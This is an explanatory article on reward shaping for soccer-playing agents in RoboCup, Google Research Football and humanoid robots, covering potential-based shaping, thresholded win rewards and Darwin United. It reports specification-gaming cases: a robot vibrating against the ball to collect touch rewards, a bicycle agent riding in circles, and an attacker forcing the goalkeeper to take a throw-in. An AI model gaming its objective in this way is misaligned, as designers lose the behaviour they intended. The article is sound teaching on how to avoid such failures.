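# Reward Shaping in Robot and Simulated Soccer: What Went Wrong, What Worked and What Carries Over

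## How soccer agents learn from rewards

Reward shaping is the practice of giving a learning agent extra rewards, on top of those that define its task, so that it learns faster. It is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores, without examples of correct behaviour. Researchers have applied reward shaping to soccer agents since the 1990s, first in simulators and later on robots. Soccer suits the technique because a goal is easy to define but hard to score, and a designer can separately reward each step in the long sequence of running, turning, kicking and passing that leads to one. Some agents trained this way learned to score. Others hovered beside the ball, rolled along the ground instead of walking, crowded together, or fell over once their software moved from a simulator to a real robot.

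### A single attacker

The simplest case is one attacker, a ball and an empty goal. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, trained such a player in a two-dimensional simulator. The *state* of the game at each time step is where the player, the ball and the goal are and how fast things are moving. The player observes this state as 58 numbers, which include the distances and angles to the ball, the goal and the corners of the field. It then picks an *action*, which can be a dash, turn, tackle or kick, with a direction and, for dashes and kicks, a power. The learned rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, here a neural network. After each action, the simulator advances one step and the player receives a number from the *reward function*. An episode, or attempt, ends when the player scores, the ball leaves the field or 500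 steps have passed.

Learning tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one, even without a shaping term. At γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away is worth 37% of an immediate one, and a goal 300 steps away is worth about 5%.

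The goal is to maximise the average return, because the same policy can do well in one episode and badly in the next. Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, write this average as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], where π is the policy, E stands for the average and R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. They add that, from any one robot's point of view, the other robots are part of how the state changes. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means that an agent's environment changes whenever its teammates or opponents learn.

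To improve the policy, Hausknecht and Stone trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. The algorithm then adjusted the policy toward actions with higher estimates. The critic learns these estimates from rewards the agent has received, so if every reward so far has been zero, all actions look equally good and the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the policy.

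### Why goals alone teach a beginner almost nothing

The obvious reward for a striker is one point per goal and nothing otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, one that arrives only for the rare events that define the task. A beginner acts more or less at random, so it gets this reward only if random play produces a goal. In *Half Field Offense*, Hausknecht, Mupparaju and colleagues (2016) tested a player that chose randomly among dashes, turns, tackles and kicks. It jittered around its starting position and never scored or even approached the ball, and they left it out of the results. Hausknecht and Stone had met the same obstacle a year earlier. They found it "disappointing that reward engineering is necessary" but concluded that they had to reward the steps leading up to a goal as well.

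How sparse a goal reward is depends on what the agent can do in one action. Hausknecht and colleagues also tested a random player that chose among ready-made skills, such as dribbling toward the goal and taking the best available shot. It scored in 41% of episodes on an empty goal, 1.8% against one defender and 0.1% against two. Enough lucky goals occurred for learning to start. An agent with the same skills, which received +1 for a goal and −1 for any other ending, learned to score in 91.1% of episodes on the empty goal and 88.9% against one defender. Better exploration can also help. *Curious Exploration and Return-based Memory Restoration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an agent with the low-level actions learned to score from a goal-only reward, using a method that pushed it toward unfamiliar situations. Agents can therefore learn from goal-only rewards, but this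 is nearly impossible with low-level actions and undirected exploration.

The usual remedy is to train on a modified reward:

R' = R + F

Here R is the reward that defines the task, F is the *shaping reward* for intermediate behaviour, and R' is what the agent receives. Hausknecht and Stone's version pays, at each step,

The player's reward is the drop in its distance to the ball plus three times the drop in the ball's distance to the goal. The player also receives 1 point when it first gets within kicking range and 5 points for a goal.

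The last term is R and the rest is F. The factor of 3 keeps the first term from cancelling the reward for kicking the ball toward the goal. Suppose the player kicks the ball ten units straight toward the goal and stays where it is. The first term subtracts 10 because the ball is now farther from the player. Without the factor, the ball's progress toward the goal would add exactly 10, and the kick would earn nothing. With the factor, the progress adds 30, so the kick earns a net 20.

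The agents then learned in stages. They were earning small rewards for approaching the ball by about episode 1,500, learned to kick it toward the goal between episodes 2,000 and 8,000, and started scoring around episode 10,000. All seven agents that Hausknecht and Stone trained with their preferred algorithm learned to score on an empty goal. Three of them did so more reliably than the hand-written program that had won RoboCup's 2D league in 2012, although they took longer to score.

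The agent maximises R' rather than R, the reward the designer cares about. Potential-based shaping bases its rewards only on changes in a score assigned to each state, and it provably leaves the best policies unchanged. Other shaping rewards do not have this guarantee.

### The platforms, and what each leaves out

Most of the early work used software from RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) dates the project to 1997 and gives its aim as fielding a team of humanoid robots that beats the human world champions in 2050. In its 2D simulation league, players, ball and field are flat shapes. Each player is a separate program with a partial, noisy view of the game and little chance to communicate, so the league keeps much of the difficulty of teamwork but leaves out legs, balance and balls in the air.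 The 3D league adds simulated robot bodies but still involves no real hardware. Some leagues with physical robots have used small wheeled machines. The Standard Platform League gave every team the same small humanoid, the NAO. These robots had to see and make decisions using onboard computers, but they played in teams of five or seven rather than eleven.

Keepaway is one part of the 2D game. Stone and Sutton (2001), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning toward RoboCup Soccer*, typically set three "keepers" against two "takers" in a square of 20 by 20 metres, and an episode lasted until the keepers lost the ball. A keeper with the ball used 13 distances and angles to choose between holding it and passing to a particular teammate, and hand-written skills handled everything else. The keepers received one unit of reward for every time step in possession, and since every episode ends, Stone and Sutton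 needed no discounting. For someone studying rewards, keepaway is unusual mainly because its natural reward is so frequent. It also has no goals and no trade-off between attack and defence, and Stone and Sutton gave the players noise-free vision in all directions, which the 2D game does not.

Half-field offense, used in the experiments above, puts attackers and defenders in one half of the pitch, and play stops when the attack ends. It brings back scoring, and therefore the sparse reward, but leaves out the full-length match, free kicks and offside.

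Google Research Football is much closer to the real sport. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, built it from a football video game, with eleven players a side, fouls, cards, corners, offside and players who tire. Agents don't control the players' bodies directly. They choose among 19 commands such as "short pass", "sprint" and "shot", and the game engine carries them out. In the original set-up, the agent controls only one player at a time, while built-in rules move the others. Kurach and colleagues briefly included a command for switching the controlled player but removed it because trained policies used it to leave defending to the built-in rules. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, have agents control every player at once except the goalkeeper, whom the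 built-in program still controls.

In soccer built on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, players must produce every movement through the forces on their bodies. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) used jointed humanoid figures in teams of two. These players have to keep their balance and can collide, but the game leaves out most of the team and most of the rules. Simulated motors also do not wear out or overheat, unlike real ones.

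Tasks on real humanoids are smaller still. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a small robot called the OP3 to play one-against-one, which the paper describes as substantially simpler than the full RoboCup problem. Labiosa and colleagues point out that a motion-capture system around the pitch supplied precise positions, so the robot had to do much less perception itself.

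The Booster T1 is larger, at 1.18 metres tall with 23 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements). In *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025) taught it to walk to a ball, kick it at a goal and go after it again, using its own camera. Without opponents or teammates, the policy scored in 79.5% of simulated trials and in 10 of 15 trials on the robot. A humanoid's kick is hard to reward. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) explains that the useful signal is an impact lasting under ten milliseconds, and that feedback about where the ball went comes only later. The best shooting result it cites for a full-size humanoid is an average miss of 0.73 metres from 3 metres away, with the ball reaching 13.1 metres per second.

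No platform tests a reward on every part of soccer. Rewards that work in Google Research Football haven't been tested on keeping a robot upright, and those that work for a single T1 haven't been tested with other players sharing the ball.

### Four causes of bad behaviour

Two agents can misbehave in the same way for different reasons, so a fix that works for one may not help the other. Four causes account for most failures.

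A *misspecified reward* is one whose highest-scoring behaviour is not what the designer wanted. Suppose a striker earns a point per touch and learns to tap the ball back and forth in front of an open goal until time runs out. The learning algorithm is working correctly, and more training would only make the tapping more efficient, so the designer has to change the reward.

Now suppose a striker earns points only for goals, loses a little for each fall, and stands still for the whole match. Scoring would earn more than standing still, so the reward ranks the two correctly. But the striker has never scored, and it has learned only that moving leads to falls. This is *stalled learning*, in which an agent settles on a poor behaviour because it never finds one that would earn more reward. Raising the value of a goal doesn't help an agent that never scores. Designers can help by making the better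 behaviour easier to find, for instance by starting episodes close to the goal, supplying ready-made skills, improving exploration or adding a shaping reward.

In a *poor equilibrium*, which requires at least two learners, no player gains by changing its own behaviour alone, although the team plays badly and would gain if several players changed together. For example, four teammates may all chase the ball because a player who runs into space alone never gets a pass, and a player who passes into empty space alone gives the ball away. Opponents can get stuck in the same way, when both sides settle into a strategy that a newcomer would easily beat. Better exploration by each agent alone may not help. The fix has to change whom the agents learn with and against, or how teammates learn together. In self-play, where an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, that can mean using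 a more varied pool of opponents.

*Simulator mismatch* is a difference between simulation and reality that makes a behaviour good in one and bad in the other. It can cause failures even when training goes entirely to plan. For example, a simulated striker might turn quickly by sliding on its standing foot, but on real turf the foot grips and the robot falls over. Designers can correct the simulator, penalise the sliding, or vary the simulator's friction and delays during training so that the policy cannot depend on one setting. Mismatch matters most for zero-shot transfer, in which a policy moves from simulation to a robot without further training.

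A designer can often tell the causes apart by scoring the bad behaviour and a good one, perhaps hand-written, with the reward function used in training. If the bad behaviour gets the higher return, the reward is misspecified. If the good one does, learning has probably stalled. But if the good behaviour gets a higher return only when other players change too, the team is in a poor equilibrium. A high return in simulation and a low one on the robot suggest that the simulator is at fault. The test can mislead because causes can combine. Players crowding around a ball may be collecting a reward for being near it, or may have no teammate able to pass, or both. A shaping reward added to restart stalled learning can also be misspecified, so much of the soccer work consists of correcting earlier fixes.

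### Robot soccer after RoboCup 2026

On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, two teams of humanoid robots played eleven against eleven for the first time. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. RoboCup presented it as a full match. The match lasted one half and followed the official competition, according to *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions*, a press release from DFKI, the research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen.

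The official games were smaller. In the competition where UT Austin's team came fourth of 22, each side had one goalkeeper and two strikers (UT Austin, 2026). Only four teams had entered the year before. RoboCup had meanwhile merged the Standard Platform League and the old Humanoid League, and many teams now buy their robots. *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University's team kept its humanoid title with the Booster T1. B-Human played in another division with the Booster K1.

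According to DFKI, all the teams now use motions trained with reinforcement learning, and many got theirs from the robot's manufacturer. B-Human trained its own motions for running, shooting and standing up. It won all eight of its official games and averaged 9.2 goals per game. DFKI says that training its own motions gave B-Human a decisive advantage, which is plausible, but the team also had a passing game it had refined for years.

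People still write much of the player's behaviour above the level of movement by hand. UT Austin's team coded the coordination between its robots before the matches. In 2024, Labiosa and colleagues went further than most by training four separate policies to make the NAO's decisions when contesting the ball, playing in midfield, finishing near the goal and taking up position. But hand-written rules chose between these policies (an opponent within half a metre of the ball triggered the contest policy), and B-Human's existing software handled walking and vision. Labiosa's team won seven of eight games in the league's second division, scoring 39 goals and conceding 7. In a test on physical robots against a weakened defender and goalkeeper, the full system scored in 6 of 10 attempts, and in none of 10 without the midfield policy.

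Because of this division of labour, not every failure can be traced to a reward. At RoboCup 2026, UT Austin's free-kick routine repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate when no teammate was on the field. The fault was in the team's game logic, so changing a reward function would not have fixed it.

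## Choosing the objective: goals, goal difference or winning

Before adding a shaping reward, a designer has to choose R, the reward that defines the task. In soccer, R could be based on goals scored, goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) or only the final result. These choices can favor opposite tactics. Potential-based shaping will not fix a poor choice, because it does not change which policies are best for R.

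Suppose a team trails by one goal and has time for one more attack, which it can play in two ways:

| | Cautious play | All-out play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of scoring | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of conceding | 0% | 40% |
| Expected change in goal difference | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Chance of drawing level | 10% | 25% |

In this example, an agent rewarded for goal difference plays cautiously when a goal behind and loses nine times out of ten. An agent rewarded only for the result attacks, because losing by two is no worse than losing by one. When a goal ahead, it plays cautiously and always wins. An agent rewarded only for goals scored attacks in both cases, and when ahead it fails to win 40% of the time. When the scores are level, rewarding goal difference and rewarding the result lead to the same play, since a goal for either side decides the match.

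### Thresholded rewards

Colin McMillen met this problem in RoboCup's four-legged league, where teams of Sony AIBO robot dogs played twenty-minute matches. Other teams' robots behaved the same way in the last minute as in the first. For the 2005 competition, his team wrote rules by hand, along the lines of playing very aggressively if losing with one minute left (McMillen, 2006, *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning*). He wanted a way to derive such rules instead of guessing them.

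McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, replace the expected score with

J(π) = E[f(D)]

where D is the goal difference at the final whistle, and f(D) is 1 if D is positive, 0 if it is zero and −1 if it is negative. The function f is the threshold. J is then the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, and the size of a win or defeat drops out.

The best policy now depends on the score and the clock, so the state must include both. McMillen and Veloso turn each state s into a triple (s, t, d), where t is the number of steps left and d is the current goal difference. Every reward is zero until t reaches 0, when the team receives f(d). Their algorithm first finds the best choice for every possible score with one step left, then uses the values of those choices to find the best choices with two steps left, and continues back to kick-off.

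Their example treats a whole team as one agent with three plays. At each step, balanced play gives each side a 5% chance of scoring. Offensive play gives the team 25% and its opponent 50%, and defensive play gives them 1% and 2%. Balanced play has the best expected goal difference, at zero, so a team that maximises goal difference uses it for the entire match. With one step left, the three plays have these values under the threshold:

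| Score with one step left | Balanced | Offensive | Defensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One goal behind | −0.95 | **−0.75** | −0.99 |
| Level | **0** | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| One goal ahead | 0.95 | 0.50 | **0.98** |

With two steps left and the scores level, balanced play produces a one-goal lead (worth 0.98) 5% of the time and a one-goal deficit (worth −0.75) 5% of the time. The average value is 0.0115, slightly better than even, because the team protects leads and gambles when behind, although neither side is stronger when both play normally.

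Over 120 steps, a team that always chose balanced play would win 44.2% of matches, lose 44.2% and draw the rest. The policy that maximises the thresholded result wins about 50%, loses 35% and draws 15%. McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random games of the same form in which the opponent was more likely to score than the team, whichever play the team chose. Maximising expected score gave an average result of −0.0659, and maximising the thresholded result gave +0.1971. A weaker team could therefore win more often than it lost if it could switch between plays with different risks.

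Most of the benefit comes late in a match. On a sample of 60 of these games, the exact solution averaged 0.1699, while a team that ignored the threshold until 80 steps remained averaged 0.1612, with fewer than half as many states to compute.

These calculations use a toy model with known scoring chances and an opponent that never adapts. *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems* (McMillen, 2009) reports a harder test in a simulated game of capture the flag. McMillen's team played 3,000 matches against each of six fixed strategies and won more than it lost against all of them. Against one defensive strategy, it won 935 matches and lost 775 even though it averaged fewer points per match than its opponent (0.51 to 0.76), because it typically won by one point and lost by two.

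The evidence from real robots is thinner. McMillen measured two plays over 24 ten-minute AIBO matches, with three robots a side. A balanced play scored 35 goals and conceded 42 in twelve matches. A play with all three robots in defence scored none and conceded 22. From these figures the algorithm derived a sensible policy of playing normally when level or behind and defending when ahead. The policy was predicted to win only about six percentage points more often than it lost. McMillen could not test it at length on the robots, three of which had already broken during the experiments.

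### The cost of rewarding only the result

McMillen and Veloso could calculate their best policy because they knew the chances of scoring. A reward for winning helps an agent that learns by trial and error much less, because it arrives only once per match and so is even sparser than a reward for goals. Discounting also shrinks the reward, so that at γ = 0.99 a win 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.004% of an immediate one. It distorts goal difference too, because, measured from kick-off, a goal in the first minute counts for far more than a winning goal in the last.

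This reward also gives a team no reason to prefer good play to bad once the result is beyond doubt. A team five goals down with a minute left gets −1 whatever it does. In his earlier work on learning, McMillen noticed a similar weakness in a small grid world, where the agent stopped exploring once it had a good enough chance of reaching a target. If the target was easy, the agent could settle for moving back and forth between a rewarding square and a worthless one, even though staying on the rewarding square would have earned more.

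One compromise is to reward the result and add a bonus for the margin of victory. In McMillen's thesis, a win by m points earns a reward of k + m − 1, a draw earns 0 and any defeat earns −k. With k = 1, a three-point win is worth three times a one-point win, so the team tries to run up the score. Against an evenly matched capture-the-flag opponent, this cut its predicted advantage in wins over losses from 13 percentage points to 2. With k = 10, the team kept nearly all of its advantage against that opponent and still won by more against weak ones. The formula suits a tournament that uses goal difference to separate teams with equal results, although such a tournament would also count the margin of defeats, which the formula ignores.

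### Darwin United and the ranking of objectives

Another way to combine objectives is to rank them and use each one only to break ties on those above it. This is called *lexicographic ordering* because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. For soccer, a designer might compare teams on results first, then on goals, then on whether they got near the ball.

Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, built nearly this for the 2D simulation league at RoboCup-98. They did not use reinforcement learning. They used genetic programming, which starts with a population of computer programs, scores them, and makes new ones by recombining and randomly altering those that score well. Each team consisted of eleven programs that shared a set of subroutines. The score, called *fitness*, covers whole matches and has no step-by-step rewards. Lower fitness is better, so a team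 tries to minimise this total:

| Item, from least to most important | Contribution to fitness |
| --- | --- |
| Getting near the ball | 0 to 0.001, lower for getting closer |
| Kicking the ball | 0 to 0.01, lower for kicking it when possible |
| Territory | 0 to 0.1, lower for keeping the ball in the opponent's half |
| Being "alive" | 1 for a player that never turns or never runs forward, otherwise 0 |
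| Scoring | −1 per goal |
| Result | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a defeat |

Andre and Teller chose the scales so that each item would outweigh all the earlier ones together. In the first generations, when no team can score, tiny differences in approaching and kicking the ball decide which programs survive. Once teams score, those differences hardly matter, so the guidance fades on its own. Hausknecht and Stone, by contrast, rewarded their lone striker for distance at the same rates throughout its training.

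The ranking is not quite strict. In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller limit the scoring bonus to 10 points. A team that scored ten times and lost would get 40 − 10 = 30, the same as a team that drew 0–0, so only the minor items would separate them. Fitness is also averaged over several matches, so a large enough improvement in a minor item can offset a very small drop in the chance of winning. Both effects probably mattered little in practice.

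Two other choices in the table had more influence on tactics. First, goals conceded count only through the result, so a 1–5 defeat gets a better fitness than a 0–1 defeat. This gives a losing team an incentive to attack, as in the example of the last attack. Second, a draw is scored only a third of the way from a defeat to a win, as in leagues that award three points for a win and one for a draw. McMillen and Veloso put the draw halfway. Suppose a team is level and considers a gamble that wins 30% of the time, loses 40% and otherwise draws. Under McMillen and Veloso's values, the gamble averages −0.10, which is worse than the draw's 0. Under Andre and Teller's result scores, where lower is better, it averages 28, which is better than the draw's 30.

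Besides using the ranking, Andre and Teller spent about two hours writing crude subroutines for running to the ball and kicking it, which evolution could then change. They also arranged opponents in order of difficulty. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. It then faced players that stood still and kicked the ball upfield, and after scoring against them it met the 1997 RoboCup champion, AT Humboldt. Only teams that scored against the champion went on to play other successful teams. A team that failed a stage received the worst possible fitness for every match it missed. Andre and Teller did not report results without the ranking, the subroutines or the series of opponents, so each one's contribution is unknown.

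At RoboCup-98, Darwin United won one match, lost one and drew one. It finished behind seventeen teams, around the middle of the standings. This was a respectable result for programs evolved largely from basic turns, dashes and kicks, at a time when prominent researchers in the league considered learning from those commands futile.

### When an unplanned tactic wins

Darwin United drew with the winner of its group, a team that Andre and Teller considered much better. They attribute the result to an *offside trap*. In soccer, an attacker may not receive a pass while standing beyond the second-last opponent, usually the last defender in front of the goalkeeper. Defenders can exploit this rule by moving upfield together, which leaves the attackers behind them offside. Nobody programmed this tactic into Darwin United. It evolved in matches against AT Humboldt, which was still a strong competitor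 in 1998, according to *The RoboCup-98 Teamwork Evaluation Session*.

Andre and Teller present the trap as a non-human style of play, although human defenders have long used it. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. At one end is a robot arm that was meant to stack a Lego block on another block but flipped it over instead, because its reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. At the other end is Move 37, which helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They concede that no objective test separates the two kinds of solution.

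The offside trap is similar to AlphaGo's move in that it was surprising but served the objective. Andre and Teller wanted a team that won under the simulator's rules, they wrote that aim into the fitness function, and the trap helped the team get a result. Surprising behaviour alone is a poor reason to call an objective misspecified. By contrast, a robot that vibrates against the ball to collect rewards for touching it gives up the match for a shaping reward. A humanoid that rolls along the ground to score is a harder case, because it does score, but a designer who wanted it to walk left that requirement out of the objective.

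The trap evolved against one opponent and might have depended on that opponent's habits. It also worked against a different team, which is encouraging, but that was only one match. A designer who wants robust play should test such a tactic against attackers who time their runs to beat it.

### The goalkeeper who had to take the throw-in

In Google Research Football, an attacker that was supposed to beat a goalkeeper one-on-one reportedly kicked the ball out of play instead. The goalkeeper was the only player available to take the throw-in, so it had to leave the goal, giving the attacker a clear shot.

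This account appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Krakovna and colleagues compiled partly from outside contributions. The entry cites a presentation by Kurach and colleagues at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, as the original source and credits Michael Cohen for the example. It links to the paper on the simulator rather than to a recording or slides. It includes no video, description of the reward, or figures for how often the agent used the trick or scored from it. The story is plausible because it fits the rules of the game and traces back to the people who built the simulator. But a three-sentence summary of a talk cannot support claims about how often such tricks arise or which learning algorithms find them.

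If the account is accurate, the reward for scoring worked as it should, and the mistake was in the exercise. In a full match, kicking the ball out gives possession to a team with ten other players who can take the throw-in while the goalkeeper stays in goal. Removing those players but keeping the throw-in rule turned a bad move into a good one. A designer who wanted to train finishing would have ended up rewarding something else, even with a sensible reward function.

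### Rules, restarts and endings

The simplest fix would be to end the episode when the ball leaves the field, as Hausknecht and Stone did with their lone attacker. The kick would then earn no goal, and the agent would have to beat the goalkeeper. This would change the best behaviour without changing the reward for a goal. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count the training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. Kurach and colleagues made a similar fix by removing the command for switching players.

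Ending episodes early also has side effects. In half-field offense, for instance, the opponent never gets to counterattack. The team choosing between a 10% and a 25% chance of scoring would no longer face the 40% risk of conceding, so all-out play would look better whatever the score. A policy trained this way may attack very well but be reckless in a full match. The designer could correct this by letting play continue after the attackers lose the ball, or by penalizing them for losing it in a dangerous position.

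A reward can also favour ending the episode early. Suppose a designer deducts one point per time step to discourage a striker from dawdling, gives 20 points for a goal, and ends the episode when the ball goes out. Ignoring discounting, a striker that needs 60 steps to score gets 20 − 60 = −40, while one that kicks the ball out after ten steps gets −10. Raising the goal reward above 50 would make scoring the better choice, as would deducting points for the time remaining when the ball goes out.

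The rules of the game can change which tactic is best. For the AIBO experiments, McMillen removed the goalkeepers and stopped enforcing the rule that kept defending field players out of their own goal box, partly so that one person could referee. These changes may have made the play with three defenders better at protecting a lead than it would have been under the competition's rules. Under those rules, the best policy might have been to keep attacking for longer.

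## Rewarding progress to the ball without rewarding repetition

After settling the task reward R, the designer can choose the shaping reward F. A striker has to reach the ball long before it can score, so designers often start by rewarding contact with the ball. The simplest way is to give a small bonus for each touch, but this led to one of the best-known failures of reward shaping.

### The robot that vibrated

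A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to go up to it and vibrate, touching it as fast as possible. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attribute the robot to David Andre and Astro Teller, the designers of Darwin United.

Neither version of Andre and Teller's own paper on Darwin United reports the incident. In the longer version, Andre and Teller explain that the team's fitness function credits a kick only if the ball then rolls just out of kicking range. A player vibrating against the ball would gain nothing under this rule. They may have written the rule after seeing a player do this, but they don't say so.

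*Specification Gaming Examples* also lists the robot, but its entry cites Ng and colleagues and credits another collection for the example, so it is not independent evidence. People usually tell the story without reward values or training details, and it is unclear whether the robot was a physical machine. The story illustrates a mechanism well but is little evidence of how often that mechanism causes trouble.

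A similar failure with a bicycle is better documented. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected rewards while heading toward the goal and lost nothing while heading away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 lecture on Ng and colleagues' paper, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function." *Specification Gaming Examples* differs from this account and has the bicycle circling the goal.

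### How much repetition can earn

Suppose a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, each touch earns 0.05, and γ = 0.99. A striker that touches the ball on every second step forever has a return of

0.05 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2.51

Another striker dribbles toward the goal, touches the ball on every tenth step and scores after 100 steps. Its ten touches are worth about 0.33 and its goal, after discounting, about 0.37, for a return of about 0.70. The reward is misspecified because vibrating earns more than three times as much as scoring.

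Scoring pays better only if the goal is worth about 6 or more. This threshold depends on the situation:

| Situation | Goal value needed |
| --- | --- |
| As above | about 6 |
| The robot can vibrate fast enough to touch the ball on every step | about 13 |
| γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99 | about 27 |
| Scoring takes 300 steps instead of 100 | about 41 |

The higher discount factor in the third row increases the value of an endless series of touches more than it increases the value of a distant goal. A goal reward of 100 would be enough in all four cases, but the designer would have to anticipate them.

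Another fix is to reward contact only once, as Hausknecht and Stone did with their bonus for first getting within kicking range. *Kick-motion Training with DQN in AI Soccer Environment* (2022) uses a penalty instead. Its simulated robot loses 0.1 on every step until it touches the ball, and nothing after that. The robot therefore benefits from reaching the ball early, and touching it again earns nothing from this part of the reward. But neither method guides an untrained player toward the ball, because until the player reaches it, a step in the right direction earns the same as a step away.

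### Paying for changes in a score

A reward for getting closer provides a direction, and the bicycle example suggests making it safe by subtracting as many points for moving away as it adds for moving closer. Klassen illustrates this with a road that has four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move along the road loses 1 point, reaching the goal gains 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each forward move, that move gains 2 points in total. The bicycle can then go forward and back forever, gaining 2 − 1 = 1 point per round trip, which eventually adds up to more than the goal is worth. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each backward move, a round trip loses 2 points, just as it did before shaping.

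Ng and colleagues turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that a policy is best for R + F if and only if it is best for R, whatever scores the designer chooses.

Adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps, with the usual discounting, shows why loops no longer pay:

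[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks toward zero as the episode gets longer, and the designer can make it exactly zero by giving final states a potential of zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the player started and not on what it did.

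This time, a potential replaces the touch bonus. It is −0.05 for every metre between the player and the ball, and zero once the episode is over. The striker starts 10 metres from the ball, so its potential there is −0.5. The goal is again worth 1.

| Behaviour | Return from shaping | Return from the goal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stands still forever | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Runs to the ball and vibrates forever | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
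| Runs to the ball and scores after 100 steps | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

Each time the vibrating striker backs half a metre away from the ball, it loses 0.02475 in reward. When it returns one step later, it gains 0.025, which discounting reduces to 0.02475. The loop therefore yields no net reward, so scoring is better than vibrating, however small the reward for a goal.

The striker that stands still receives a reward of 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.005 on each step, for a discounted total of 0.5 over an endless episode. It gains no advantage by standing still, since running to the ball earns the same 0.5 sooner. Each step of waiting adds 0.005 but reduces the discounted value of the later reward by 0.005.

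This potential leads the striker only as far as the ball. To guide it further, the designer could also subtract 0.15 for every metre between the ball and the goal, which would keep the one-to-three ratio Hausknecht and Stone used.

### Why the best actions stay the same

The proof that Klassen presents works one decision at a time. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest average return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which splits this return into the next reward and everything after it:

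Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

E averages over the possible next states s′, and max selects the best next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and both add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first two potentials on the right are the shaping reward F. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

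Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F. With discounting and bounded rewards it has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the highest return available under the shaped reward. In any state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

The same subtraction works for the value of any policy. If a policy's average return from some state is 0.1 below the best possible, it is still 0.1 below after shaping. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy. The proof assumes a single learner, so teams whose players learn together need a separate argument.

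Ng and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the task, because any other added reward may then make a worse policy look best. The touch bonus, for example, is harmless if the goal is worth 10 and the striker can always score within 100 steps as described above, but harmful if the goal is worth 1. A designer who knows only the bonus cannot rule out the harmful case.

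Without discounting, if a shaping reward adds up to zero around every loop, all routes between two states must give the same total, and the total from a fixed starting state can serve as the potential. A reward that does not come from a potential must therefore have some loop with a nonzero total. An agent may keep repeating a loop with a positive total, or may avoid a loop with a negative total that the task requires, such as returning to defend after an attack.

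### Progress rewards in practice

Designers often reward progress without using the exact formula. Hausknecht and Stone paid for the plain drop in distance, which leaves out the factor γ. The difference is small:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

At γ = 0.99, leaving out the factor is the same as adding a direct reward of 1% of the potential on every step. With the potential from the striker example, a striker 10 metres from the ball would lose 0.005 per step. This penalty is probably harmless for a lone striker that should be going to the ball anyway.

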